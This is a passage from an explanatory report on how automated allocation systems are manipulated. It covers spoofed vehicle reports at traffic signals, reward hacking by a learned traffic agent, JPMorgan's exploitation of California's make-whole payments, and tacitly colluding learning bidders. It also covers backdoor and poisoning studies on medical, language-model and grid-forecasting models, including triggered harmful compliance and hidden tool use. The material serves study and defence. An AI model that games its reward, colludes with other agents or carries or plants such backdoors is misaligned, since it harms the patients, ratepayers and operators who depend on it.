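The learned controller in Cologne still beat the fixed timetable under the strongest attack in the table. But the timetable may have been a poor one, since its average wait was seven times the learned controller's normal wait. According to CCAT, Stern thinks cities will eventually put learned controllers on real signals.

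### Outside exploitation and reward hacking

In the attacks on I-SIG and the learned controllers, an outsider exploits the way a system pursues its objective. Reward hacking can happen without an outsider. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as an agent exploiting a loophole in its reward instead of solving the intended task.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a simulated motorway where a learned program controlled some of the cars. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a proxy, the average speed of all cars. The program stopped a car on the slip road and left it there. Traffic on the motorway no longer had to make room for merging cars, so the average speed stayed high while the drivers behind the stopped car remained stuck. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that the term "reward hacking" unfairly blames the agent, which has correctly optimised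 a flawed objective.

The two problems need different fixes. Without the attacker, I-SIG would soon return to normal, but the slip road would stay blocked. Checking the data would not clear the road, because the stopped car is really there. The designers would have to change the system to reward short journeys.

The data an outsider supplies can also be true, as with the leaking mains. A driver who really approached North Road slowly could hold the green light as long as the false car did, and JPMorgan used its bids to exploit payment rules in California's electricity market. If a controller keeps learning while in use, false reports could also corrupt its reward, much like false feedback to a hospital scheduling agent.

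### Checking reports against the road

I-SIG had no independent information about the attacker's car. Chen and colleagues suggested checking the car's messages against data from cameras or from the vehicle detectors that many cities have already buried at stop lines. But a traffic camera covers only about 100 metres, while the radio messages reach about 300, and the most damaging false positions are usually near the far end of the radio range.

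Several of the same researchers later worked on this problem. Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, start with the cars the camera can see and use a standard model of driving to estimate where the cars behind them should be. The model sets the spacing between two cars at

s = v × τ + d,

where v is the speed, τ is the driver's reaction time and d is the stopping distance. At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a stopping distance of 8 metres, the next car should be about 30 metres behind. The further a reported position is from the estimate, the more suspicious it is.

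The detector then removes the five most suspicious cars one at a time, rerunning the planner each time. If removing a car sharply reduces the total delay, the detector flags that car. At the hypothetical junction, removing the false car cuts the delay from 1,350 seconds to 750 (44 per cent). If none of the traffic data were false, removing any one car would cut the delay by about 7 per cent at most.

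In simulations of the two attacks on I-SIG, the detector caught at least 95 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 7 per cent of honest snapshots. It made no mistakes when all cars were connected, but when only a quarter were, reducing false alarms to 1 per cent meant catching only about 70 per cent of attacks. Some false alarms occurred when an honest driver stopped in an empty lane to cut into the queue next to it, and I-SIG treated the stopped car as a sign of a long queue.

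The planner ran about 70 to 140 times in each simulation of a little over an hour, so a 7 per cent false alarm rate would mean roughly five to ten false alarms per simulation. Shen and colleagues suggest combining the results of several snapshots before acting. An attacker who knew about the detector could choose less conspicuous positions, though these would probably cause less delay.

*Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks* (Zhang, Mao and Feng, 2026) uses a learned model to predict how cars will move and flags any that deviate from the prediction. The method is designed to detect attacks on the cars themselves, but a signal operator could try the same approach.

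### Capping the influence of one vehicle

A cap limits the damage from a report even if nobody can tell that it is false. Minimising total delay already provides one. If n cars are waiting elsewhere, holding a green for h more seconds adds n × h seconds of delay. If the late car would otherwise wait w seconds, holding the green is worthwhile only when

n × h < w.

If 20 cars are waiting and a late car could otherwise wait 20 seconds, the planner should hold the green for less than one extra second. Five-stage planning had a similar effect in I-SIG, where a late car could usually extend a green by no more than four seconds. A city with slower roadside computers could set a fixed limit on how long one car can extend a green, but a real driver arriving alone would then sometimes have to wait through another red light.

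This kind of cap fails if one report can create a whole queue. I-SIG could require a second connected car before it accepts that a queue exists. But if only a quarter of cars are connected, spread randomly through traffic, a real queue of eight cars has a 37 per cent chance of containing fewer than two connected cars, so the signal would often overlook drivers who are waiting.

*A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) describes earlier work on training methods that limit how sharply a learned controller's decisions change when its input changes slightly. These methods may not help much against 10 false cars per lane, which is a large change.

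Saleh and colleagues suggest checking whether a reported queue grows faster than is physically possible. If a lane can take one car every two seconds, its queue cannot grow by more than five cars in ten seconds, so a jump of ten in that time must be false. An attacker could evade this check by adding the false cars gradually.

Stern proposes that neighbouring junctions compare their counts, although the Minnesota simulation did not test this. A false queue would stand out because the previous junction would have no record of those cars passing through. Cars that join from side streets and car parks would also cause mismatches, so the comparison would work best on roads with few entrances between the signals.

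## JPMorgan's bids in the California electricity market

Between September 2010 and November 2012, a subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan collected payments far above market prices from grid operators in California and the Midwest, using bids that the market rules mostly allowed. JPMorgan admitted the facts. The grid operators chose power plants with optimisation programs that used no learned model. Bids are harder to check than reports of cars at a traffic signal, which an operator can compare with camera footage, because a bid is an offer to trade and doesn't describe anything a camera or meter could contradict.

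### How the program chooses plants and pays them

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the state's wholesale electricity market. Companies that control power plants submit bids, and CAISO's dispatch program uses the bids to find the cheapest combination of plants. The day-ahead market sets a schedule for each hour of the next day, and the real-time market adjusts it shortly before the power flows. A company that has sold power a day ahead can buy some of it back in real time, which in effect means paying another plant to produce it.

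A bid has up to three parts: a price for starting the plant, a lump sum for running it at its lowest stable output (the minimum load), and a price for each megawatt-hour (MWh) above that. CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Expedited Treatment* (2011) explains that the program counts all three when it looks for the cheapest combination, but only the last one can set the market price. A plant that the program selects may therefore earn too little at the market price to cover its other costs. CAISO covers the gap with a make-whole payment:

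make-whole payment = bid costs − market revenue, or zero if revenue is higher.

If a plant bids $50 per MWh and the market price is $30, it receives another $20 per MWh. CAISO expected that without these payments, companies would add their start-up and minimum-load costs to their energy bids, which would distort the market price.

The bid costs in this formula are what the company asked for, not what it spent. CAISO let companies register a minimum-load price of up to twice the estimated cost, to cover expenses missing from the estimate. Normally, a company that asks for too much loses the sale to a cheaper plant. Most of JPMorgan's strategies bypassed this safeguard.

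### The twelve strategies

JPMorgan acquired the rights to several gas plants in 2008, when it bought the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. The Californian plants dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and their electricity usually cost more to generate than the day-ahead market price, which averaged $30 to $35 per MWh. JPMorgan owed about $170 million a year in rent for these plants, although another company was subleasing them until at least the end of 2010. In January 2010, JPMorgan rented two other units at Huntington Beach to gain experience of the market before it regained the first of its subleased plants. It lost money on the Huntington Beach units for eight months.

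The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates these markets. Its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes 12 strategies that JPMorgan then used, nine in California and three in the Midwest. Two combined low day-ahead bids with higher real-time bids that led the operator to reduce the plants' output.

Six of the bidding strategies relied on the physical limits of power plants. A plant can't change its output instantly and may have to stay on for a minimum number of hours, so the program sometimes keeps it running even when its bid is far too high. From April 2011, JPMorgan bid −$30 per MWh for the last hours of one day and $999 for the first two hours of the next. The program scheduled each day separately, so it had committed to running the plant before the higher bid entered its calculations. CAISO then paid $999 per MWh while the plant reduced its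 output, when the market price was about $12.

The remaining four strategies used reliability rules. When CAISO needed a plant to run at a certain output to keep the grid stable, it often had to pay the plant's bid price, however high.

Some attempts failed. In Michigan, JPMorgan raised a plant's stated minimum run time from 4 hours to 20 after the program had scheduled it for the end of a day. This would have earned about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas, but a human operator intervened. The plant didn't need to run for 20 hours, so this was also a manipulated input. It is the only case in which FERC found that JPMorgan had broken a specific market rule. Another strategy lost $139,000 in a day because the Midwest operator's software blocked the make-whole payments.

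### One strategy from bid to payment

JPMorgan began its first strategy at Huntington Beach on 8 September 2010. Each unit could produce between 91 and about 225 megawatts. JPMorgan registered a minimum-load price of about $8,200 an hour, or $90 per MWh, which was twice the estimated cost. For every MWh above the minimum, it bid −$30, the lowest price allowed, which meant it was offering to pay CAISO to take the power.

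At full output, the average price of the bid was

(91 × $90 − 134 × $30) / 225 ≈ $18.50 per MWh.

JPMorgan's negative bids made an expensive plant look cheaper than the market price, so the program often scheduled it. JPMorgan rarely had to pay anyone to take its power, because every scheduled plant receives the market price even if it bid less.

In real time, JPMorgan offered to buy the power back at about 120 per cent of the day-ahead price. This was usually a little above the real-time price, so the program accepted the offer and ordered the plant down to its minimum output.

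On 22 September 2010, one of the units earned $143,930 from day-ahead sales, and JPMorgan paid $71,968 to buy power back. Gas and other operating costs came to $106,567, so the unit lost $34,605 at market prices. But it also received $159,987 in make-whole payments, which turned the loss into a profit of $125,382.

The payment was so large because of an adjustment in CAISO's formula. To avoid guaranteeing the cost of power that a plant never delivered, CAISO multiplied both the energy bid costs and the day-ahead revenue by the share of the scheduled power above the minimum that the plant had produced. This share was zero for a plant running at its minimum, so the formula left out the −$30 bids that had got the plant scheduled and all the day-ahead revenue, including revenue from the minimum output that the plant did deliver. The formula still counted the $90 minimum-load price in full.

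CAISO illustrated the problem with a hypothetical 400-megawatt plant. For one hour, the plant offers its first 100 MWh for $10,000, although they cost $5,000 to produce, and bids −$30 per MWh for the other 300. The program calculates an average price of $2.50 per MWh. The market price is $35 per MWh in both the day-ahead and real-time markets, and the plant offers to buy back the 300 MWh at $40 per MWh. The table compares the result with the outcome if the formula counted all the day-ahead revenue.

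| | Original formula | All day-ahead revenue counted |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead sale of 400 MWh | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Real-time purchase of 300 MWh | −$10,500 | −$10,500 |
| Make-whole payment | $8,500 | $0 |
| Real cost of 100 MWh | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Profit | $7,000 | −$1,500 |

The make-whole payment is $8,500 rather than $10,000 because the plant was willing to buy power back at $40 per MWh but paid only $35, and the formula counts the $1,500 difference as a gain. In total, CAISO pays $12,000 for 100 MWh, or $120 per MWh, when the market price is $35.

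The program minimised the total cost of the bids, as designed. JPMorgan's profit came from a payment that CAISO calculated afterwards with a different formula. The −$30 bids lowered the cost in the program's calculation but not the payment.

By 10 March 2011, the two Huntington Beach units had received $34.6 million in make-whole payments and made a profit of $27 million before rent. In October 2010, JPMorgan staff had prepared a "blue sky" estimate that the California plants could earn between $1.5 billion and $2 billion after rent by 2018 if similar bids kept succeeding.

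### How the monitors noticed

In January 2011, CAISO saw that make-whole payments had reached $16 million in December, after previously varying between $5 million and $11 million a month. They passed $20 million in January. In mid-February, CAISO's market monitors, who watch for abuse, noticed abnormally large payments to several plants, some of which had almost doubled their registered minimum-load costs.

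The bidding practice accounted for 43 per cent of the $132 million in make-whole payments that CAISO made from August 2010 to February 2011. This was a small amount in a $9 billion market, so the monitors might have missed it if they had looked only at total spending on electricity.

When the monitors phoned to ask about the bids, JPMorgan's traders said they wanted CAISO to select the plants and wanted to respond to the real-time market. They did not mention make-whole payments. CAISO later fined the company $486,000 for handing over its daily profit estimates late.

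In March 2011, CAISO asked FERC to let it count all of a plant's day-ahead revenue whenever the plant ran below its schedule on CAISO's orders. FERC (2011) accepted the change in May. This was the first of four emergency rule changes that JPMorgan's bids prompted in 2011 and 2012, three in California and one in the Midwest. FERC backdated each change so that the company could not keep profiting while the request was pending.

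JPMorgan moved on to the $999 strategy at the start of April 2011, within weeks of CAISO's first request, and received about $26 million in make-whole payments by 18 June. That month, CAISO (2011) asked for another emergency change and described paying prices "at or near the bid cap" of $1,000 to get reliability services it had already bought. FERC (2011) approved the change in August, noting that CAISO wanted to guard against "further variations of the same bidding practices".

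From July 2011 to February 2012, JPMorgan bid its plants at cost. It then started four new strategies, which led to a second FERC investigation and another emergency change. By then CAISO also had a broader safeguard, which let it pay a plant the market rate instead of the bid price when it needed the plant for reliability. According to CAISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013), the safeguard saved $227 million in 2012, almost all of it on JPMorgan's plants.

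### Legitimate trading or manipulation

On 30 July 2013, FERC approved a $410 million settlement in which JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million in profits, of which $124 million went to California. JPMorgan admitted the facts about its bids and the resulting payments but neither admitted nor denied any violation. FERC's enforcement staff had concluded that all 12 strategies were market manipulation, but because of the settlement no court ruled on this. A consumer advocate quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *JPMorgan settles energy market rigging case for $410 million* said the amount seemed like "a very small fine", but CAISO's head of market monitoring disagreed.

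There is a serious argument that JPMorgan was only trading. Companies are supposed to look for profit within the published rules, and if the rules reward the wrong thing, the operator should change them. CAISO acknowledged that companies were allowed both to register double the estimated cost and to bid −$30. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices* notes that the bids appeared to comply with CAISO's rules and that the make-whole formulas were "entirely objective". If following the rules can still count as fraud, a company can't easily tell which profitable bids are safe, and it may avoid some that would help the market.

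A mistake by CAISO also caused part of the overpayment. CAISO (2011) conceded that the adjustment factor was not part of its approved market rules, although JPMorgan's bidding made the error more expensive. In a technical bulletin, CAISO (2011) estimated that not counting revenue from minimum output had added about $32 million to make-whole payments over seven months.

FERC holds that a company can deceive through its conduct. In 2005, after the energy company Enron's schemes in California, the US Congress gave FERC broad powers against manipulation because no list of forbidden bids could be complete. FERC's staff found JPMorgan's bids fraudulent because the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software, although the company expected them to lose money at market prices.

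One test is whether a bid would make sense without the make-whole payment. JPMorgan's bids on 22 September 2010 clearly would not have. The test can't settle every case, because make-whole payments exist to cover useful plants that sometimes lose money at market prices. But those plants run at a loss because the grid needs them, whereas JPMorgan bid low to get its plants scheduled and then bid to have most of their output cancelled. This makes the trading defence hard to accept for this strategy.

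The same approach would let the reservoir's operator penalise Town C for leaving its mains unrepaired on purpose. The operator would need evidence of the town's motive, because a town that couldn't afford the repairs would have the same meter readings.

### Computing selection and payment together

CAISO's first correction made the payment formula count the revenue that a plant had earned when the program selected it. A more thorough defence would calculate the payments for each possible schedule before choosing one. The program would then minimise

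total payments = market payments + make-whole payments

instead of the total cost of the bids. If it could foresee that the hypothetical plant would cost $12,000 for 100 MWh, it would probably choose another.

The day-ahead program, however, runs before the company submits its real-time bids, so it can't account for the plant later buying back most of its power. The $999 strategy relied on a similar gap between one day's bids and the next. The calculation would also be much harder, because the market price depends on which plants the program selects. It would still leave out operators' manual orders, and companies would look for bids that exploit the new objective.

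Other markets that settle in stages have the same weakness. Local network operators can pay customers to change their electricity use when lines are congested. *Stochastic Mean Field Game for Strategic Bidding of Consumers* (Silani and Tindemans, 2024) explains that customers who expect these payments can adjust their day-ahead bids to profit from them, which can make the congestion worse. This is known as increase-decrease gaming. According to *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (2025), price caps and long-term contracts reduce the profit but do not remove the incentive.

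Operators therefore still need monitors. California's monitors succeeded partly because JPMorgan took so much so quickly, roughly $8 million a month in make-whole payments. Total make-whole payments normally varied by several million dollars from month to month, so the monitors would have had to compare individual plants to spot a company that took a tenth as much.

### Recent cases involving batteries

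Batteries now offer similar opportunities. In April 2026, FERC approved a settlement with Terra-Gen, an energy company that had sold CAISO a service called regulation-down. The service requires a battery to take excess power from the grid, and the owner has to buy that power. Utility Dive reports that the case concerned a 65-megawatt battery system and a wind facility near Los Angeles between July 2020 and April 2022.

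When real-time prices were high, Terra-Gen either claimed that the batteries were out of service or disconnected them from CAISO's automatic control. It had to pay charges for not providing the service, but these cost less than buying the power, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Like JPMorgan, Terra-Gen profited because it could back out of a day-ahead commitment in real time at little cost.

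Terra-Gen admitted breaking CAISO's market rules and FERC's rules on market behaviour and candour, but neither admitted nor denied manipulation. It agreed to return $681,007 in profit plus interest and pay a $4.95 million penalty, about seven times the profit. JPMorgan's penalty was a little over twice the profit it returned. CAISO's *Allocation of Disgorged Funds from FERC Order Doc. IN26-2-000* (2026) says CAISO will divide the returned money among the companies that trade on its market, in proportion to the demand they served during the period.

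A slightly earlier settlement is closer to the JPMorgan case because it involved make-whole payments. JD Supra's *Avoiding Enforcement Risk* describes how a group of companies called the Sonoran Entities sent CAISO outage notices implying that their battery had to be empty before each outage. The program then scheduled the battery at uneconomic times, which led to improper make-whole payments. The companies returned about $2.5 million and paid a $1 million penalty.

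Monitors can check cases like these more easily because they can ask for evidence that a battery was out of service, whereas there is no equivalent record to check for a bid of −$30.

### Learning agents as bidders

JPMorgan developed its strategies partly by trial and error. It received daily reports on which of its plants the program had selected and at what price, and FERC's staff found that JPMorgan could usually predict the program's response to a strategy after testing it. A bidding agent trained by reinforcement learning could test strategies in the same way, but much faster, in a simulated market. The agent would be earning the profit its owner wanted, so this would not be reward hacking.

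In simulations, AI bidding agents have learned to raise electricity prices. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies*, a 2020 study of a simulated UK market, found that learning agents offered power at both the highest and the lowest price allowed. In the simulation, a price cap of £150 kept the market price at a reasonable level.

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) tested whether learning bidders would also coordinate. They simulated a small grid with four competing power plants, each controlled by its own agent. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Each saw only its own output, its own profit, and the market prices across the grid. The researchers trained them for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 versions of the market.

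Prices rose furthest above competitive levels when power lines had limited capacity. This doesn't prove that the plants coordinated, because a plant has little competition when the lines that could bring in cheaper power are full. To test for coordination, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three suspicious cases and forced one plant to pursue short-term profit. In two of them, rivals responded by lowering their bids, which cut into that plant's profit, and later raised them again. This punishment disappeared when the researchers removed the agents' memory and made them give very little weight to future profit.

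Bids often stayed high even then, so limited line capacity explains part of the increase. The third case had high prices but no sign of punishment. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call their results an "alarm bell" rather than conclusive evidence.

These agents kept prices high, whereas JPMorgan exploited separate make-whole payments, which the experiment did not include. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* cites two studies that may be the closest work, since they used learning agents to simulate increase-decrease gaming. To rediscover JPMorgan's first strategy, an agent would have to learn that a loss at market prices can lead to a larger payment later. This seems feasible if its reward includes that payment, because the strategy needs only a very low bid followed by a slightly high one. A grid operator could use such agents to look for loopholes in a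 new payment rule before adopting it.

Bidding agents that learn their own strategies would also complicate enforcement, because FERC must prove a culpable state of mind to establish manipulation. JPMorgan's staff had written a presentation about a new strategy that captured make-whole revenue. A company whose agent found the same strategy might have no such document, and FERC would then have to show that managers saw the payments in their profit reports and let the agent continue.

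## Poisoned training data in hospitals and electricity forecasting

CAISO could rewrite its payment rules to close the loopholes JPMorgan had used, because people had written those rules and could read them. A learned model stores its rule as thousands or even billions of numbers, so an attacker who corrupts its training records can change the rule without leaving any text that someone could correct.

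There appears to be no documented case of data poisoning in a working system that allocates medical care or electricity. The evidence consists of hypothetical scenarios, laboratory experiments, simulations and a real break-in at a company that distributes models.

### How false records change a model

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to make its total error on the training examples as small as possible:

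total error = error on genuine records + error on false records.

The training program cannot separate the two parts, so it fits the false records as well as the genuine ones.

A hypothetical hospital predicts whether intensive-care patients will survive by averaging the outcomes of similar patients in its archive. If 6,000 of 10,000 similar patients survived, it predicts a 60 per cent chance of survival. An attacker who changes 250 survivals to deaths lowers the prediction to 57.5 per cent. A larger archive dilutes the effect, so with 100,000 similar patients, the same 250 changes would lower the prediction only to 59.75 per cent. This general loss of accuracy affects everyone a little, and the hospital can notice it by comparing predictions with what happened to later patients.

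A backdoor works differently. Suppose the attacker's 250 false records all contain an unusual combination of entries, the trigger, and all end in death. For a new patient whose file contains the trigger, the model averages only the records that share it:

predicted survival = s × k / (k + m),

where k is the number of genuine records with the trigger, s is the share of those patients who survived, and m is the number of false records. If no genuine record contains the trigger, k is zero and so is the prediction, however large the archive. Predictions for everyone else stay almost the same.

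The size of the archive matters again if the trigger also occurs naturally. If one real patient in 1,000 has the trigger and 60 per cent of those patients survive, an archive of 10,000 contains 10 such patients, and predicted survival falls to about 2 per cent. An archive of a million contains 1,000 such patients, and predicted survival is 48 per cent.

Most learned models are more complicated than an average, but experiments on them show the same contrast. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested three standard types of model on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. Giving training examples the wrong labels visibly lowered accuracy. Backdoors worked on at least 96.7 per cent of the pictures with a trigger, and accuracy on pictures without one fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

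Some newer models are not trained separately for each task. They use a table of examples each time they make a prediction, so a false record in the table could affect the next decision. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested two of these models on records of network traffic. Both stayed more than 99 per cent accurate when 10 per cent of the examples had wrong labels, but a backdoor in 2 per cent of the examples worked every time.

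### Four hypothetical attacks on health care

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41 security studies to construct eight hypothetical attack scenarios. The researchers did not attack any hospital system, and they describe no real incident. The attacker is usually an insider, such as a radiology technician or a data analyst, who can add or change records as part of the job but cannot reach the model's code. Four of the scenarios involve organs, emergency care, operating rooms and a model that many hospitals share.

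In the organ scenario, someone with access to historical transplant data alters 500 to 1,000 of more than 100,000 records. A model trained on this data to help match organs to patients then overestimates how long recipients at certain hospitals will live, so those hospitals receive more organs. Unlike the German doctors, who had to falsify the data of each patient they wanted to help, this attacker would influence every later decision by changing the archive once.

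A hospital's name appears in all of that hospital's genuine records, so it isn't a rare trigger. Suppose the archive contains 2,000 transplants from one hospital and 85 per cent of the recipients survived the first year. An attacker would have to change 100 deaths to survivals to raise this to 90 per cent, or 200 if the hospital had 4,000 transplants. The number depends on the hospital's own records, not on the size of the national archive. Each false survival would contradict a death certificate, so comparing the archive with the official register of deaths could expose the attack.

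Abtahi and colleagues worry that nobody would look for poisoning in a model that allocates organs. US hospitals perform only about 40,000 transplants a year, so a small bias against one group of patients could take years to show up in the statistics. Doctors also can't test a suspicious model by giving organs to the wrong people. Even unintended bias can last for decades. A formula for kidney function long included an adjustment for race that delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation, until the adjustment was removed in 2022.

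The attack requires a model trained on the altered archive. Among national rules for allocating livers, Britain's transplant benefit score comes closest to such a model. A classic MELD score would not change unless someone refitted the formula to the altered data.

In the crisis triage scenario, an insider alters 300 to 500 records from earlier emergencies so that certain groups appear less likely to survive. During the next shortage, a model trained on these records ranks members of those groups lower for ventilators or intensive-care beds. Even a small shift could change who receives treatment. If a hospital has ten ventilators and the tenth and eleventh patients on the list have predicted survival rates of 61 and 60 per cent, lowering the tenth patient's rate by two points gives the last ventilator to the eleventh.

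The fault might do no harm in normal times, when there are enough ventilators for everyone. In an emergency, staff would have little time to audit the model, and people might later blame the deaths on the difficult conditions. Hospitals probably have far fewer records from past crises than from ordinary care, so several hundred false records could make up a large share of the crisis data. This would strengthen the attack but also make it easier to find.

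The third target is a scheduling agent, a program trained by reinforcement learning to plan the use of operating rooms. The attacker sends it false feedback so that it favours certain surgeons or departments. Suppose the agent can give the best morning slot to Team A or Team B, and that staff rate both schedules 7 out of 10 on average. An insider then replaces 200 of the 1,000 ratings for Team A's schedule with false tens. The average rises to

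(800 × 7 + 200 × 10) / 1,000 = 7.6.

An agent that always picks the schedule with the higher average would now give Team A the slot every day. The false ratings move the average by less than a tenth but change the decision completely. Abtahi and colleagues call this reward hacking, although the agent is pursuing a reward that someone else has falsified, rather than exploiting a loophole in it. Managers could look for false ratings by checking them against facts the insider doesn't control, such as when each operation started and finished.

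In the shared-model scenario, the attacker either works for a company that sells medical AI or has broken into it. The attacker adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned examples while the company trains a general model for medical images or text. Between 50 and 200 institutions then buy the model and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own records. If the backdoor survives fine-tuning, every institution has the same fault but sees only its own few strange cases. Abtahi and colleagues compare this with the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders altered a company's software before thousands of organisations installed it. SolarWinds is a precedent for the method of distribution, but not for a poisoned medical model.

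### Where the figure of 100 to 500 comes from

Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model regardless of how much data it is trained on. If this is true, a hospital with a million records is no safer from this kind of attack than one with 10,000.

The claim rests on laboratory experiments with success rates between 60 and 95 per cent. Abtahi and colleagues give these experiments medical labels in their summary, but most of them used standard collections of text or everyday pictures, and the ones on scheduling used simulated environments. Abtahi and colleagues' explanation is that a model usually goes through its training data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples give it 750 to 1,250 chances to learn the backdoor. Repetition can't be the whole reason, because genuine records are repeated just as often. A better explanation, suggested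 by the formula for the intensive-care example, is that genuine records without the trigger provide no evidence against what the model learns from the false ones.

The strongest evidence comes from a study of language models by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. They also varied the amount of clean text and trained three models for each setting, 72 in total.

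The planted fault was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, because the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

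Souly and colleagues also taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The same was true when they fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

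This is good evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share in language models, but the number needed isn't always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a different backdoor in a model with 4 billion parameters, meant to make it use a software tool without the user's knowledge when a trigger appeared. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered and not their share, but no attempt succeeded with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common only at about 1,000. The attacker also needed enough clean examples for the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

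A planted fault in an allocation system has to produce a specific, believable decision, so it might be closer to the hidden tool use than to the gibberish. Gibberish in a patient's file would alert the first person who read it. The number of samples an attacker needs therefore has to be measured for each model and fault.

### Tables of patient records

Many allocation models are much smaller than these language models and learn from tables with one row for each patient. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in four types of model trained on real intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to predict which patients would die. The trigger was a pattern of missing measurements, which are common in emergency records.

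When Joe and colleagues poisoned 0.4 per cent of the training data (which would be 60 records in a set of 15,000), the attack worked 98 per cent of the time on the simplest model, a linear one. With 2 per cent poisoned, a standard 0-to-1 score for distinguishing patients who died from those who survived fell by as much as 0.45 on records containing the trigger. On ordinary records, it fell by about 0.01 on average.

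Language models that read clinical notes are also vulnerable. In *BadCLM* (2024), researchers planted a backdoor in a model that predicts deaths in hospital. The trigger worked about 90 per cent of the time, both in making the model predict death for patients who lived and in making it predict survival for patients who died. Without the trigger, the model was still about 89 per cent accurate.

These results show that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model that learns from patient records. Joe and colleagues varied the share of poisoned records without enlarging the archive, so it remains untested whether the same number of poisoned records would be enough in a larger one.

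There is also a theoretical reason to expect simple models to behave differently. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger has to be, meaning how far it must move a record from its normal values. If π is the poisoned share of one class of examples and α is the strength needed when π is small, then

α ∝ π^(−1/2) for a linear model, and
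α ∝ π^(−1/4) for a network that learns its own features.

If the archive grows a hundredfold while the number of false records stays the same, π falls to about a hundredth of its earlier value. The attacker then needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong against the network. In experiments on images, networks that learned their own features could also be attacked with weaker triggers. Even for these networks, the theory implies that the required trigger strength depends on the size of the archive.

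A trigger in a patient's record can only be so extreme, because a blood pressure ten times as far from normal would look like a typing error. A large archive may therefore protect a simple model better than Abtahi and colleagues' claim implies. The linear model in Boston was probably easy to attack because each record covered 17 measurements over 48 hours, giving 816 cells that could be filled or empty, so the trigger could differ from normal records in many places at once. Britain's transplant benefit score has only 28 inputs, which leaves an attacker much less room to hide an unusual pattern.

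For small tables, the figure of 100 to 500 is therefore an extrapolation. It could be too high, as the example of 60 records suggests, or too low for a simple model with few inputs. In a table of 1,000 patients, 250 false records would make up a quarter of the data, and someone might notice them regardless of how they affected the model.

### A backdoor in electricity forecasts

Local electricity grids increasingly depend on forecasts of solar power and other small sources. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated a backdoor called GridTroj in a neural network that makes such forecasts, which an optimisation program then used to run a local grid. GridTroj makes the model produce a harmful forecast whenever the trigger appears, whereas attackers who falsify live inputs have to distort each forecast they want to change.

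In the threat model, the attacker can alter training data and later place a trigger in the recent measurements fed to the model. They can observe the inputs and outputs of both the forecasting model and the optimisation program, but they don't know the model's design or settings. The attacker wants the trigger to cause costly decisions while forecasts remain normal on other days.

The researchers tested three tasks on standard test networks with 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses. The first was to keep voltage within safe limits while wasting little power. The second was economic dispatch, with batteries and purchases from the main grid. The third combined both and added electric car charging.

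The table shows averages across the four networks. The gap is how much worse each result was than the best possible decision with perfect knowledge. The last two columns show how often voltage left its safe range or, in the combined task, how often the system failed to meet voltage or car-charging requirements.

| Task | Gap with clean model | Gap with GridTroj | Violations with clean model | Violations with GridTroj |
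|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 87.3% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Combined | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

The backdoor raised operating costs by about 17 per cent compared with the clean model for economic dispatch (1.185 / 1.013 ≈ 1.17), and by about 24 per cent for the combined task. The figures for voltage control include penalties for unsafe voltage, so they do not measure cost alone. Violations remained below 1 per cent on average in every task, which suggests that the attack mainly makes the network more expensive to run.

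BackTime, an earlier backdoor method, distorted the forecast more than GridTroj but caused smaller losses. In the combined task, GridTroj did about 1.7 times as much damage per unit of distortion.

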